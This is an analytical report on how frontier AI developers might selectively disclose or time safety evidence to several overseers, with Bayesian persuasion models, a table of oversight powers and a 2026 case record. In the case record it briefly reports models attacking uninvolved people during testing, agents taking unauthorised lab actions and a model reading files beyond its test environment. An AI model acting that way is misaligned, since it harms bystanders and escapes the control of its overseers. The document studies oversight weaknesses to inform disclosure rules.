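# Selective disclosure and sequencing by AI developers facing several overseers

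## The problem and the ideas needed to analyse it

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and outside bodies increasingly ask to see the results. Suppose one such company has four test reports on a new model. The first found that the model refused to help a novice make a biological weapon when its safety filters were on. The second found that it gave useful help when they were off. The third found that it was poor at breaking into computer networks. The fourth tested whether the model behaves differently when it has signs that nobody is watching, and the result was ambiguous. A government testing institute and a private auditor whom the company pays are both waiting for evidence.

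The company could send all four reports to the auditor and the institute at the same time. Or it could send the auditor only the two reassuring reports, wait for a favourable opinion, and then give the institute that opinion and a copy of the model with the filters on. Every document in the second plan is genuine, but the plan probably still raises the company's chance of two favourable verdicts.

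An overseer is any body that examines a developer's model or safety evidence and gives a verdict others may act on. Selective disclosure means giving one overseer results or access that another does not get. Sequencing means choosing the order in which overseers receive evidence or decide. The verdict need not be a licence. Britain's AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers, but a worrying report from it could still make a customer or a regulator reconsider. "Approval" therefore covers any favourable verdict, from a formal permit to a clean audit opinion.

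National testing institutes, US states and private auditors oversaw frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, in late 2026. The institutes test models before release. Britain's has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and relies on goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Ten other countries have similar bodies. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted oversight laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York has a state office that registers large developers and a new enforcement unit under its attorney general, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Only the Illinois law requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).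 But six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

### What the developer can choose

A carmaker has little say over its official crash tests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) points out that in the United States, a government agency crashes the cars into walls itself and publishes the data. But an AI developer usually holds the model and most of the test results, and where no law compels disclosure, it shares only what it agrees to share. In that case, it may have up to four choices.

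A developer may choose its overseer. Under the White House agreement, each company hires its own auditor. The pledge is voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditor to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company that picks the auditor it expects to be most lenient is forum shopping. Where a statute names the overseer, as New York's does for registration, the developer loses this choice unless it can stay out of the jurisdiction.

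A developer may choose which results each overseer sees. It can leave a report out of one overseer's file, or run a test for one overseer and never run it for the other. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If single tests often mislead, a developer that runs many of them will tend to have both good and bad results on the same question, and can select which to show.

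A developer may choose which version of a model each overseer examines. One model name can cover snapshots from different weeks of training, with or without filters, and with more or less computing time for each answer. Two overseers can therefore examine different software under the same name and both report accurately on what they saw. The difference is easy to miss because both reports would have the same product name on the cover.

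A developer may also choose the order in which it discloses information to its overseers. Khantadze, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2024), in *Persuasion with Multiple Actions*, study how one party tries to influence several decision-makers, and give the example of a multinational company under investigation in several countries. Google settled with the French competition authority over display advertising in June 2021; the British authority opened its case in May 2022, and American and European charges followed in January and June 2023. When regulators act one after another, later ones can obtain what the company revealed in an early case, either from a published report or by learning that the data exist and requesting them. Google did not set the timetable for these cases, but a developer that submits a model voluntarily can often set its own.

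### Beliefs, thresholds and evidence

Whether any of these choices helps the developer depends on how an overseer uses evidence to reach a verdict. This process is usually described with probabilities.

A prior is the probability an overseer gives to the model being safe before it sees the evidence. A prior of 50% means that, of 100 models that look like this one from the outside, the overseer expects 50 to be safe. ("Safe" stands for whatever fact the overseer cares about.)

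Updating means moving from the prior to a new probability after seeing a result. If a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and an unsafe model 30% of the time, then 45 of the safe models and 15 of the unsafe ones among the 100 would pass. A pass should therefore raise the overseer's belief that a model is safe from 50% to 75%, since 45 of the 60 that pass are safe. A failure should lower it to 12.5%, since 5 of the 40 that fail are safe. A pass comes up 60% of the time and a failure 40%, so the average new belief is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%, the same as the prior. An honest test can move a rational overseer's belief up or down but cannot raise it on average, provided the overseer knows how the test works and sees the result whether it is a pass or a failure.

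The spread is useful to a developer because each overseer has an approval threshold, the lowest probability of safety at which it approves. The threshold reflects how the overseer weighs its two possible mistakes, refusing a safe model and approving an unsafe one. Let B be the benefit of approving a safe model and L the loss from approving an unsafe one, with refusal counted as zero. Approval is worthwhile when p × B is at least (1 − p) × L, where p is the probability of safety, so the threshold is L/(L + B). An overseer with a threshold of 80% behaves as though the loss were four times the benefit, and one with a threshold of 60% as though it were one and a half times the benefit. The verdict changes only at the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, a rise in the probability of safety from 65% to 75% changes nothing, but a rise from 75% to 80% turns a refusal into an approval.

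The same jump underlies the best-known example in Bayesian persuasion, the theory of how a sender who must report results truthfully can still influence a rational decision-maker by choosing what to test and show. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor and a judge who both start with a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Without further evidence, the judge acquits. The prosecutor may do better by choosing the evidence well, because the judge's action jumps from acquittal to conviction at 50% instead of rising in proportion to her belief. The case is close to that of an overseer, with the developer in the prosecutor's place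 and approval in place of conviction.

In the basic theory, a sender such as the prosecutor picks a test and reports whatever result it gives, but a real developer can withhold results. Test results are hard evidence when a developer can withhold them but cannot fake them. The effect of withholding a result depends largely on whether the overseer knows which tests exist. Suppose a developer has run two independent tests of the kind just described, and the model passed one and failed the other. An overseer who sees both results should believe the model is safe with probability 30%. An overseer who sees only the pass, and thinks it was the only test, will put the probability at 75%. If the overseer knows that the developer ran two tests and always hides failures, it can infer the missing result and return to 30%.

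Knowing that a developer may withhold results protects an overseer less than it seems to. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender who chooses both which experiments to run and which results to disclose. Each disclosed result is labelled with its experiment, so the receiver cannot mistake one test for another, and the receiver knows that the sender may be withholding something. Under two general conditions, the sender can still do as well as one who had committed in advance to report everything. The sender must always be able to run at least one experiment, and the receiver must have some "punishing" response that the sender never prefers. For an overseer, the natural punishing response is refusal. An overseer who refuses whenever results are missing may therefore stop the developer from withholding them, while still leaving it whatever it gains by designing the tests.

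When there are several overseers, one overseer's verdict can serve as evidence for the others. In an information cascade, each decision-maker follows the earlier decisions regardless of its own information. Suppose several overseers decide in turn whether to approve a model. Each starts with a 50% prior that the model is safe and approves if that probability reaches 60%. Each runs one private test that is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier verdicts but not the results behind them. The first gets a good result, moves to 70% and approves. The second also gets a good result, reaches about 84% and approves. The third gets a bad result, which on its own would put it at 30%. But it can infer from the two approvals that the first two results were good, and the three results together give 70%, so it approves too. Every later overseer is in the same position as the third and would approve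 whatever its own result, so its verdict adds no information. If the model is unsafe, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two results are both misleading, and no number of later overseers following this rule will correct the mistake.

### The two-overseer example

A small case shows where the developer's choices matter. Two overseers are assessing one model, and both start with a 50% prior that it is safe. The lenient overseer approves the model if it believes the probability of safety is at least 60%, and the strict overseer approves if it believes the probability is at least 80%. Test results are hard evidence, and the developer wants both approvals.

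If neither overseer sees any evidence, both refuse, so the developer has to show something. The lenient overseer will approve only if its confidence is at least 60%, and the strict one only if its confidence is at least 80%. The single passed test described earlier raises their confidence to 75%, which is enough only for the lenient overseer. A second, independent pass would raise it to 90% and satisfy both, but if the developer failed the second test and both overseers saw the result, it would lose the approval it could have had from the first test alone.

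The two-overseer example assumes that both overseers care about the same fact, which is a real restriction. In the model of Khantadze and colleagues, each decision-maker cares about a separate yes-or-no fact, and the facts may be related to any degree. They illustrate this with two judges and two defendants, where evidence that helps to convict one defendant tends to clear the other. When both overseers care about the same fact, they cannot reasonably draw different conclusions about safety from the same file. They may give different verdicts because their thresholds differ, but if one believes 75% and the other 50%, they have seen different evidence. In practice, a testing institute may care most about cyberattacks and a state office about incident reports, so some difference in belief is to be expected even when they see the same file.

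Khantadze and colleagues also assume that a decision is final, even if the decision-maker later learns something that makes it regret the choice. The example starts from the same assumption, though a legal right to reopen a verdict would relax it. Khantadze and colleagues use private communication with each decision-maker as the benchmark for the most the sender could get, because a public result meant for one also reaches the others. For the developer, this leaves open whether both overseers see the same evidence and which of them decides first.

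### Strategy, deception and innocent inequality

In strategic disclosure, everything the developer shows the overseer is true, but the developer has picked it, or timed it, for its effect on the verdict. A developer deceives an overseer when it reports a result that did not occur, passes off one version of the model as another, or says that a file is complete when it is not. Leaving a report out is an omission, but it becomes deception if the developer also signs a statement that the file is complete.

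Overseers can also end up with unequal evidence when nobody has tried to steer a verdict. Sometimes a government is the cause. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. It had dropped the request by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). An overseer may also be too small to use all the access a developer offers. The American testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget by ABC News' figures. Security and confidentiality rules can also keep a report inside the one agency that received it. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*,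 proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states, which would remove some of that inequality without changing what developers submit.

One way to separate strategy from innocent causes is to ask whether the developer would have disclosed the same things if the result had been different. If a security rule keeps all reports on biological weapons from a private auditor, the auditor misses favourable and unfavourable results alike. But the security explanation is hard to believe if the developer shares the favourable reports and cites security only when withholding unfavourable ones. By this test, the developers' part in the White House request looks innocent, because an official described the request as the policy for every new frontier model, whatever the tests had found.

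The standard is harder to apply from outside. An overseer sees its own file, and perhaps later another overseer's, but rarely learns why they differ. A developer can also have a sound security reason for withholding information and be glad to have it, or keep withholding the information after the reason has lapsed. The motive matters a great deal when setting a penalty, but much less for the quality of the verdict, because an overseer who mistakes a partial file for a complete one will overrate the model in the same way whether the developer removed the bad report for strategic reasons or at a government's request.

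## Listing what each AI overseer can demand and what it has been shown

Anyone writing a disclosure rule first needs to know which overseers exist, what each can demand, and what each gets only if the developer offers it. The table covers the main overseers that frontier developers faced in December 2026. The last column, which is nearly empty, matters most for selective disclosure.

| Overseer | Can require by law | Gets by agreement | When | Must anyone tell it what other overseers saw? |
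|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, information, access to the model, reports of serious incidents | A risk report on each model, from developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice | Risk report by release; documents and access on request | Partly: signatories attach available reports by outside evaluators |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | No power under the AI Act to demand a model | Access to some models | So far, after release | No |
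| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | No standing arrangement | Incidents within 15 days; summaries normally every three months | Partly: developers must publish how far outside evaluators took part |
| New York's AI office | Registration and incident reports | No standing arrangement | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Much as in California |
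| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Models, sometimes with safety filters off | Usually before release | No |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Nothing | Models | Before release | No |
| Reviewers under the US order of June 2026 | Nothing | Access under a voluntary framework | Before release | Unknown |
| Auditors of the six companies | Nothing | Whatever their contracts provide | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | No published rule |

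### What the law provides

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has the strongest powers. The EU's AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation on these models and hand it over on request. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations, the developer must also test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it examine the model through a programming interface or the source code, and appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

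These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office began with a team of 36, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The team's size probably matters as much as its powers. The Commission can use Article 92 only to judge a developer's compliance when documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The article does not give the AI Office a routine right to test every new model before release.

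The Code of Practice fills part of that gap. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. A signatory gives the AI Office a report on each new model by the time of release, explaining what risks the signatory found and why it decided to release the model. The signatory also attaches any available reports by independent outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

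That last duty is the closest thing in force to a disclosure-parity rule, but it has three gaps. It covers finished reports and leaves out the evidence behind them. A confidentiality clause in a testing contract can keep a report out of the file. And it runs in one direction, so the AI Office may learn what a British or American tester found while those testers learn nothing about what the AI Office received. (The Act has a stricter rule on applying to several certifying bodies, but that concerns high-risk systems, not general-purpose models.)

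California's law, SB 53, relies mainly on publication. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and, when it releases a new model, a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The Office of Emergency Services, but not the public, also receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally. The state has no right to test a model. A developer may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material removed and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This would cover a developer that called a partial file complete, but probably not one that left out a report without saying so.

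New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's wording and adds a state office that registers developers. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. A developer that waited until each deadline would therefore tell New York roughly 12 days before it told California, even if it had no strategic reason for that order. Rule-writers who want overseers to receive evidence at the same time will have to align deadlines like these.

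A developer may write one set of documents for several of these overseers. Anthropic, for example, maintains a single compliance framework for California's law and the EU's Code, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Shared documents make it harder to give two regulators different accounts, though the attachments, redactions and answers to follow-up questions can still differ.

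Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would set one overseer's place in the order by law. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, making it harder for developers to choose which results the evaluators see. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the new regulator would join the overseers in the table without replacing the state offices.

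### What overseers get by agreement

The overseers with the best access to unreleased models have no legal right to it. The British institute, AISI, has tested leading developers' models before release since its creation in 2023, sometimes with more access than customers get. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it ran OpenAI's models with their cybersecurity safeguards disabled. This lets a tester measure what the model can do, while a customer's tests mostly measure what the safeguards block.

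The American centre, a unit of the Commerce Department, works on a similar basis. The government renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Biden's 2023 order had earlier required companies to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026).

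In June 2026 Trump signed an order that brought back pre-release review as a voluntary process. It set a deadline of 1 August for a framework for reviewing advanced models, and officials met it. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details on the day of the first briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, and the White House would not comment on whether it would publish them. If the framework stays private, other overseers cannot know what a company that opts in has agreed to show, or when. The order also set up a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws, run by the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The clearinghouse belongs on a full list of recipients because a model that is good at finding flaws would generate evidence for it too.

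Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The article cites no statute behind the demand.

How much weight other overseers should give the American centre's verdicts depends partly on its independence. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to co-manage the centre. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where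 AI decisions were made.

ABC News found that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more of both. There is no public example of an altered finding. But because the centre has stopped publishing, overseers elsewhere already can't see whether it examined a model thoroughly, examined it briefly or had serious doubts about it.

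### Who chooses the auditors

The auditor commitment began as part of a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed with President Trump in September (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord set no dates until December.

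The companies appear to choose the auditors themselves. In the list of commitments that the White House released, which Stan reproduces, each company promises to "hire an external auditor". The list doesn't require an official to approve the choice, set qualifications for the auditor, or guarantee a minimum level of access, so it doesn't prevent forum shopping. A contract or a later rule could add any of these requirements.

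The order of the deadlines is a second weakness. Each company must hire its auditor by the end of December but has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place. A company could therefore negotiate its auditor's contract before settling the standards the auditor will check. Because each company sets its own standards, auditors could also report full compliance at two companies whose standards differ greatly. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies' compliance with the accord, according to ABC News.

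Developers already choose and pay some of their outside testers. Anthropic contracted Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs to attack the safeguards on Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and could not produce anything an attacker could use as a weapon.

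Both firms tested the model with its safeguards on, which makes sense if the aim is to test the safeguards. But their results don't show what the model would do for someone who got past them, or for an approved user of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's own tests with safeguards off gave very different results. In one exercise, the model built full working attacks on a version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts. An overseer who received only the contractors' findings could badly misjudge the underlying model, even if those findings were accurate. That did not happen here because Anthropic published both sets of figures in the same document.

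### What each overseer was shown in 2026

The year's first major case was Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April, saying it could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. The British institute published an evaluation of it that month. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

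The institute later tested a newer checkpoint, a snapshot from further along in the model's development, which succeeded in six of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that this checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done. With only ten attempts per checkpoint, luck alone could explain the rise from three successes to six, but success on the second exercise suggests a real improvement. The choice of checkpoint could therefore have changed an overseer's verdict.

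EU bodies had no access to Mythos Preview at that point. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission asking that ENISA be given access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. In June Anthropic agreed in principle to let ENISA test the model, but the agency did not start until September, according to TNW. Up to June, Anthropic could decide who got access first, because it held the model and no law then in force required it to give European testers the access it had given British ones.

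From June the American government shared that control. It imposed temporary export restrictions on the next models in the series, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users, and lifted those on Fable 5 in July. The restrictions may explain some of ENISA's wait, but probably not all of it, because another foreign government body, the British institute, was testing Mythos 5 in July, about two months before ENISA had it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes one of those tests, in which the model attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise.

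On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the British institute access. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did get access. British officials could presumably still use Fable 5.1, which went on general sale the same day, but only with its safeguards in place. Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) that the decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute.

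Anthropic did not explain the omission publicly. According to Stan, its announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. This wording suggests, but does not state, that the US government had asked for the delay.

TNW collected several explanations from outside observers. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more capacity than the American centre. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex blamed the institute's reliance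 on companies to volunteer their models, and wanted governments to make testing mandatory. The lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. None of the four suggested that Anthropic was avoiding an unfavourable verdict.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed two days later, but the order was different. A government spokesperson confirmed that the British institute tested it before release. OpenAI had just classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explains that judgement. It describes internal tests, expert assessments and outside attempts to break the safeguards, but names no government tester. ENISA had access to Astra within about a week of release.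 OpenAI seems to have controlled this order, unless the US government had quietly cleared the model first.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 alongside Astra. By then Anthropic had released the successor, Mythos 5.1. TNW noted that neither the Commission nor Anthropic said which configuration ENISA had received. In the Firefox exercise reported in Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 produced 221 full attacks in 250 attempts, compared with 245 for Mythos 5.1. In a test on open-source software, the older model achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 13 targets and the newer one on 17. The two models are close enough for ENISA's work to be useful, but a finding that the older one fell just below a danger threshold would be weak evidence that the newer one did too.

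TNW presented ENISA's tests as one of the first examples of the AI Act being applied, and cited Article 55. That article lists what developers must do, while Article 92 gives the Commission the power to examine a model. ENISA's access looks like a voluntary arrangement, reached under political pressure and the prospect of the Commission using its new powers. The Commission has not said whether that pressure was decisive.

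On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reportedly without giving them to the British institute (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later Politico revealed the White House request that American testers go first, which came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The office's head, Cairncross, was one of the two officials who would soon oversee staff from the American centre, so the office was also gaining influence over the testers.

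A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before the models went to partners. This is reasonable if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, since a government may want time to repair its own systems before more people have access, even friendly ones. But the argument is better for a short delay than a long one, and it is weak once the company has put the model on sale. The public got the models on launch day, and the British institute lost its chance to test them before release.

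The same official said this was standing policy, but that is hard to reconcile with the British institute having tested Astra three weeks earlier. American testers may have finished with Astra in time, which would fit the policy. Or the White House may have applied the policy unevenly, or adopted it later than the official implied.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request, but neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had confirmed it when The Straits Times carried the story. The reversal meant the developers could again decide whether to share anything.

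The public record reveals little about what they did with that freedom in the November releases. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The contents list of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the system card includes a report on the model's capabilities by METR, an independent evaluation group. It is unclear whether the British institute had Mythos 5.2 before release.

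On 1 December, Britain's AISI published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, which the model solved. AISI tested the model with its safeguards off, which suggests close cooperation with OpenAI, but does not state in its summary whether the tests came before or after release.

### Did any developer order its disclosures to win approval?

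Nothing public from 2026 shows that a developer did this. In the clearest case of deliberate ordering, the September request, the government set the order and the companies followed it. Anthropic largely controlled the timing of ENISA's access, which was slow, but there is no sign that it used a British or American verdict to persuade the Europeans.

Mythos 5.1 is the most suspicious case. The institute that Anthropic left out had watched the previous model attack real people in July, and in August it reported that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions in its lab. A developer that wanted to avoid a hostile examiner would have had a motive to leave the institute out, and Anthropic gave no public reason for doing so.

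Still, the evidence for that motive is weak. OpenAI had received similar criticism from the institute and gave it Astra anyway. Anthropic also published bad news about Mythos 5.1, raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosing in the system card that an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw to read files beyond its test environment. A company trying to hide the model's problems would probably have left these out. If the White House policy was already in force on 1 September, it explains the omission without any strategy on Anthropic's part. The main difficulty with this explanation is that the British institute got Astra before release in the same week.

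Three facts would largely settle the question: when each overseer received the model, which version it got, and what the developer already knew from its own tests at the time. No law or agreement in the table requires anyone to publish all three. Outsiders therefore cannot test whether the developer would have disclosed the same things had its results been different. The absence of proof that a developer disclosed selectively is weaker evidence of its innocence than it would be if there were a public record of these facts.

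Developers may also have had little to gain from careful sequencing. Neither the British institute nor the American centre had the legal power to stop a release, so a bad verdict from either would only have hurt a company's reputation and perhaps driven away customers. From August the EU could restrict a model, though it had barely begun to use its powers. Developers would gain much more from careful sequencing under the MONITOR Act, because a refusal would keep the model off the market.

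## Estimating what a developer gains by choosing what each overseer sees

We can use the two-overseer example, with its shared prior of 50% and approval thresholds of 60% and 80%, to estimate how much a developer might raise its chances of approval by choosing the evidence.

### The best test for one overseer

Suppose the developer faces only the lenient overseer, may design any test, and must report the result. A test that always revealed the truth would win approval half the time, because half of such models are safe. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method produces a less accurate test that wins approval more often.

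The probability of approval, *a*, can be at most 5/6, whatever the test. The overseer's possible beliefs after the test must average 50%. Its belief is at least 60% when it approves and at least zero when it refuses, so the average is at least 0.6 × *a*. Therefore *a* cannot exceed 0.5/0.6, which is 5/6.

To reach that limit, the developer must not waste any belief. A pass should bring the overseer to exactly 60%, because a higher figure wins nothing more. A failure should bring it to zero, because the overseer would refuse anyway. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a decision-maker exactly at the threshold does what the sender wants.)

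These two beliefs determine the test. Safe models must always pass, and unsafe models must pass two-thirds of the time. Out of 100 models, all 50 safe ones and about 33 of the 50 unsafe ones pass, so about 60% of the models that pass are safe. The overseer reasons correctly and approves 83 models, even though it knows that only 50 of them are safe.

The developer can get the strict overseer's approval at most 5/8 of the time (0.5/0.8), and reaching that limit requires unsafe models to pass a quarter of the time. In general, if the prior is below the threshold, the developer's highest possible chance of approval is the prior divided by the threshold. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor gets convictions 60% of the time (0.3/0.5), although the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty.

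A graph gives the same answer. Plotted against the overseer's belief, the developer's payoff is a step, with zero below 60% and one from there up. The developer's best payoff is the height, at the prior, of the lowest curve that never falls below the step and never bends upwards. Here that curve is a straight line from the origin to the top corner of the step, and flat after that. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this curve the concave closure, and the method works for payoffs of any shape.

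Such a test gives the lenient overseer no expected benefit. If the overseer gains 1 from approving a safe model, its threshold implies that it loses 1.5 from approving an unsafe one. There is a 50% chance that it approves a safe model, for an expected gain of 0.5, and a one-in-three chance that it approves an unsafe one, for an expected loss of 0.5. It would do equally well by refusing every model without seeing the test result. A test that always revealed the truth would give it an expected gain of 0.5.

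A real developer would probably aim a little above the threshold, because an overseer at exactly 60% would refuse after the slightest bad news from its own sources. Aiming for 65% would lower the developer's chance of approval from 83% to 77%.

### How far a developer meets the assumptions

The figures of 5/6 and 5/8 depend on a commitment assumption, which is that the sender chooses the test openly, the receiver knows how it works, and the sender cannot distort or conceal the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe several settings where this is roughly true. American prosecutors must by law disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Customers who try a free trial version of software see the result directly.

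AI developers meet the assumption only in some cases. When the British institute tests a model itself, it sees its own results, although the developer still influences them through the version and safeguards it supplies. California's duty to publish a safety framework probably commits large developers to some of their testing in advance. An industry body could also commit on its members' behalf. *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) gives the example of FINRA, the American financial industry's self-regulator, whose disclosure rules apply to future projects as well as present ones. But an overseer usually cannot tell which tests a developer has run internally, or whether the developer has shared all the results.

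A developer also cannot order a test that unsafe models pass exactly two-thirds of the time. It can make a test easier to pass by giving the attackers fewer hours or leaving the safeguards on, but it will have only a rough idea of the effect.

The two figures are therefore best read as upper bounds. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more, provided the receiver reasons correctly about what the sender is doing. They also show that allowing the sender to conceal results neither helps nor hurts the sender, as long as the receiver knows which test the sender chose and can verify the sender's reports.

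### One public file or two private ones

Suppose the developer also faces the strict overseer, and each approval is worth the same to it whether or not it gets the other. If it can show each overseer a test that the other never sees, it can treat them as two separate problems and expect 5/6 + 5/8 ≈ 1.458 approvals.

If both overseers see the same result and decide at the same time, the developer must choose between two designs. The lenient overseer's test brings both overseers to 60%, which wins one approval 83% of the time. The strict overseer's test brings both to 80%, which wins two approvals 62.5% of the time, or 1.25 on average. The strict overseer's test is better, and no mixture of the two beats it. This can be seen on the graph, where the developer's payoff now has two steps and the line from the origin to the top of the second step has a height of 1.25 at the prior.

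The developer thus gets 0.208 fewer approvals when results are public. The lenient overseer becomes 80% confident when 60% would have been enough, and producing that extra confidence means more failures. Khantadze and colleagues find that a sender restricted to public results can recover some or all of this loss by having the receivers decide one after another.

In this example, the extra approvals from private files all go to unsafe models, because safe models pass every test in either arrangement. With one public file, each overseer approves a quarter of the unsafe models. Private files raise the lenient overseer's share to two-thirds and leave the strict overseer's unchanged. A developer may still have good reasons for confidentiality.

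The size of the gain depends on how the approvals combine. Arieli and Babichenko (2019) worked out the best private disclosures for a sender whose several receivers each make a yes-or-no decision about a fact with two possible values. *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2021) reports that their work covered cases where each further approval is worth more than the last, where it is worth less, and where the sender needs a large majority. With two overseers, the extremes are needing both approvals and needing only one.

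| What the developer wants | Test that reveals the truth | Best public file | Best private files |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many approvals as possible | 1.00 expected | 1.25 expected | 1.458 expected |
| Both approvals | 50% chance | 62.5% chance | 62.5% chance |
| At least one approval | 50% chance | 83.3% chance | 95.8% chance |

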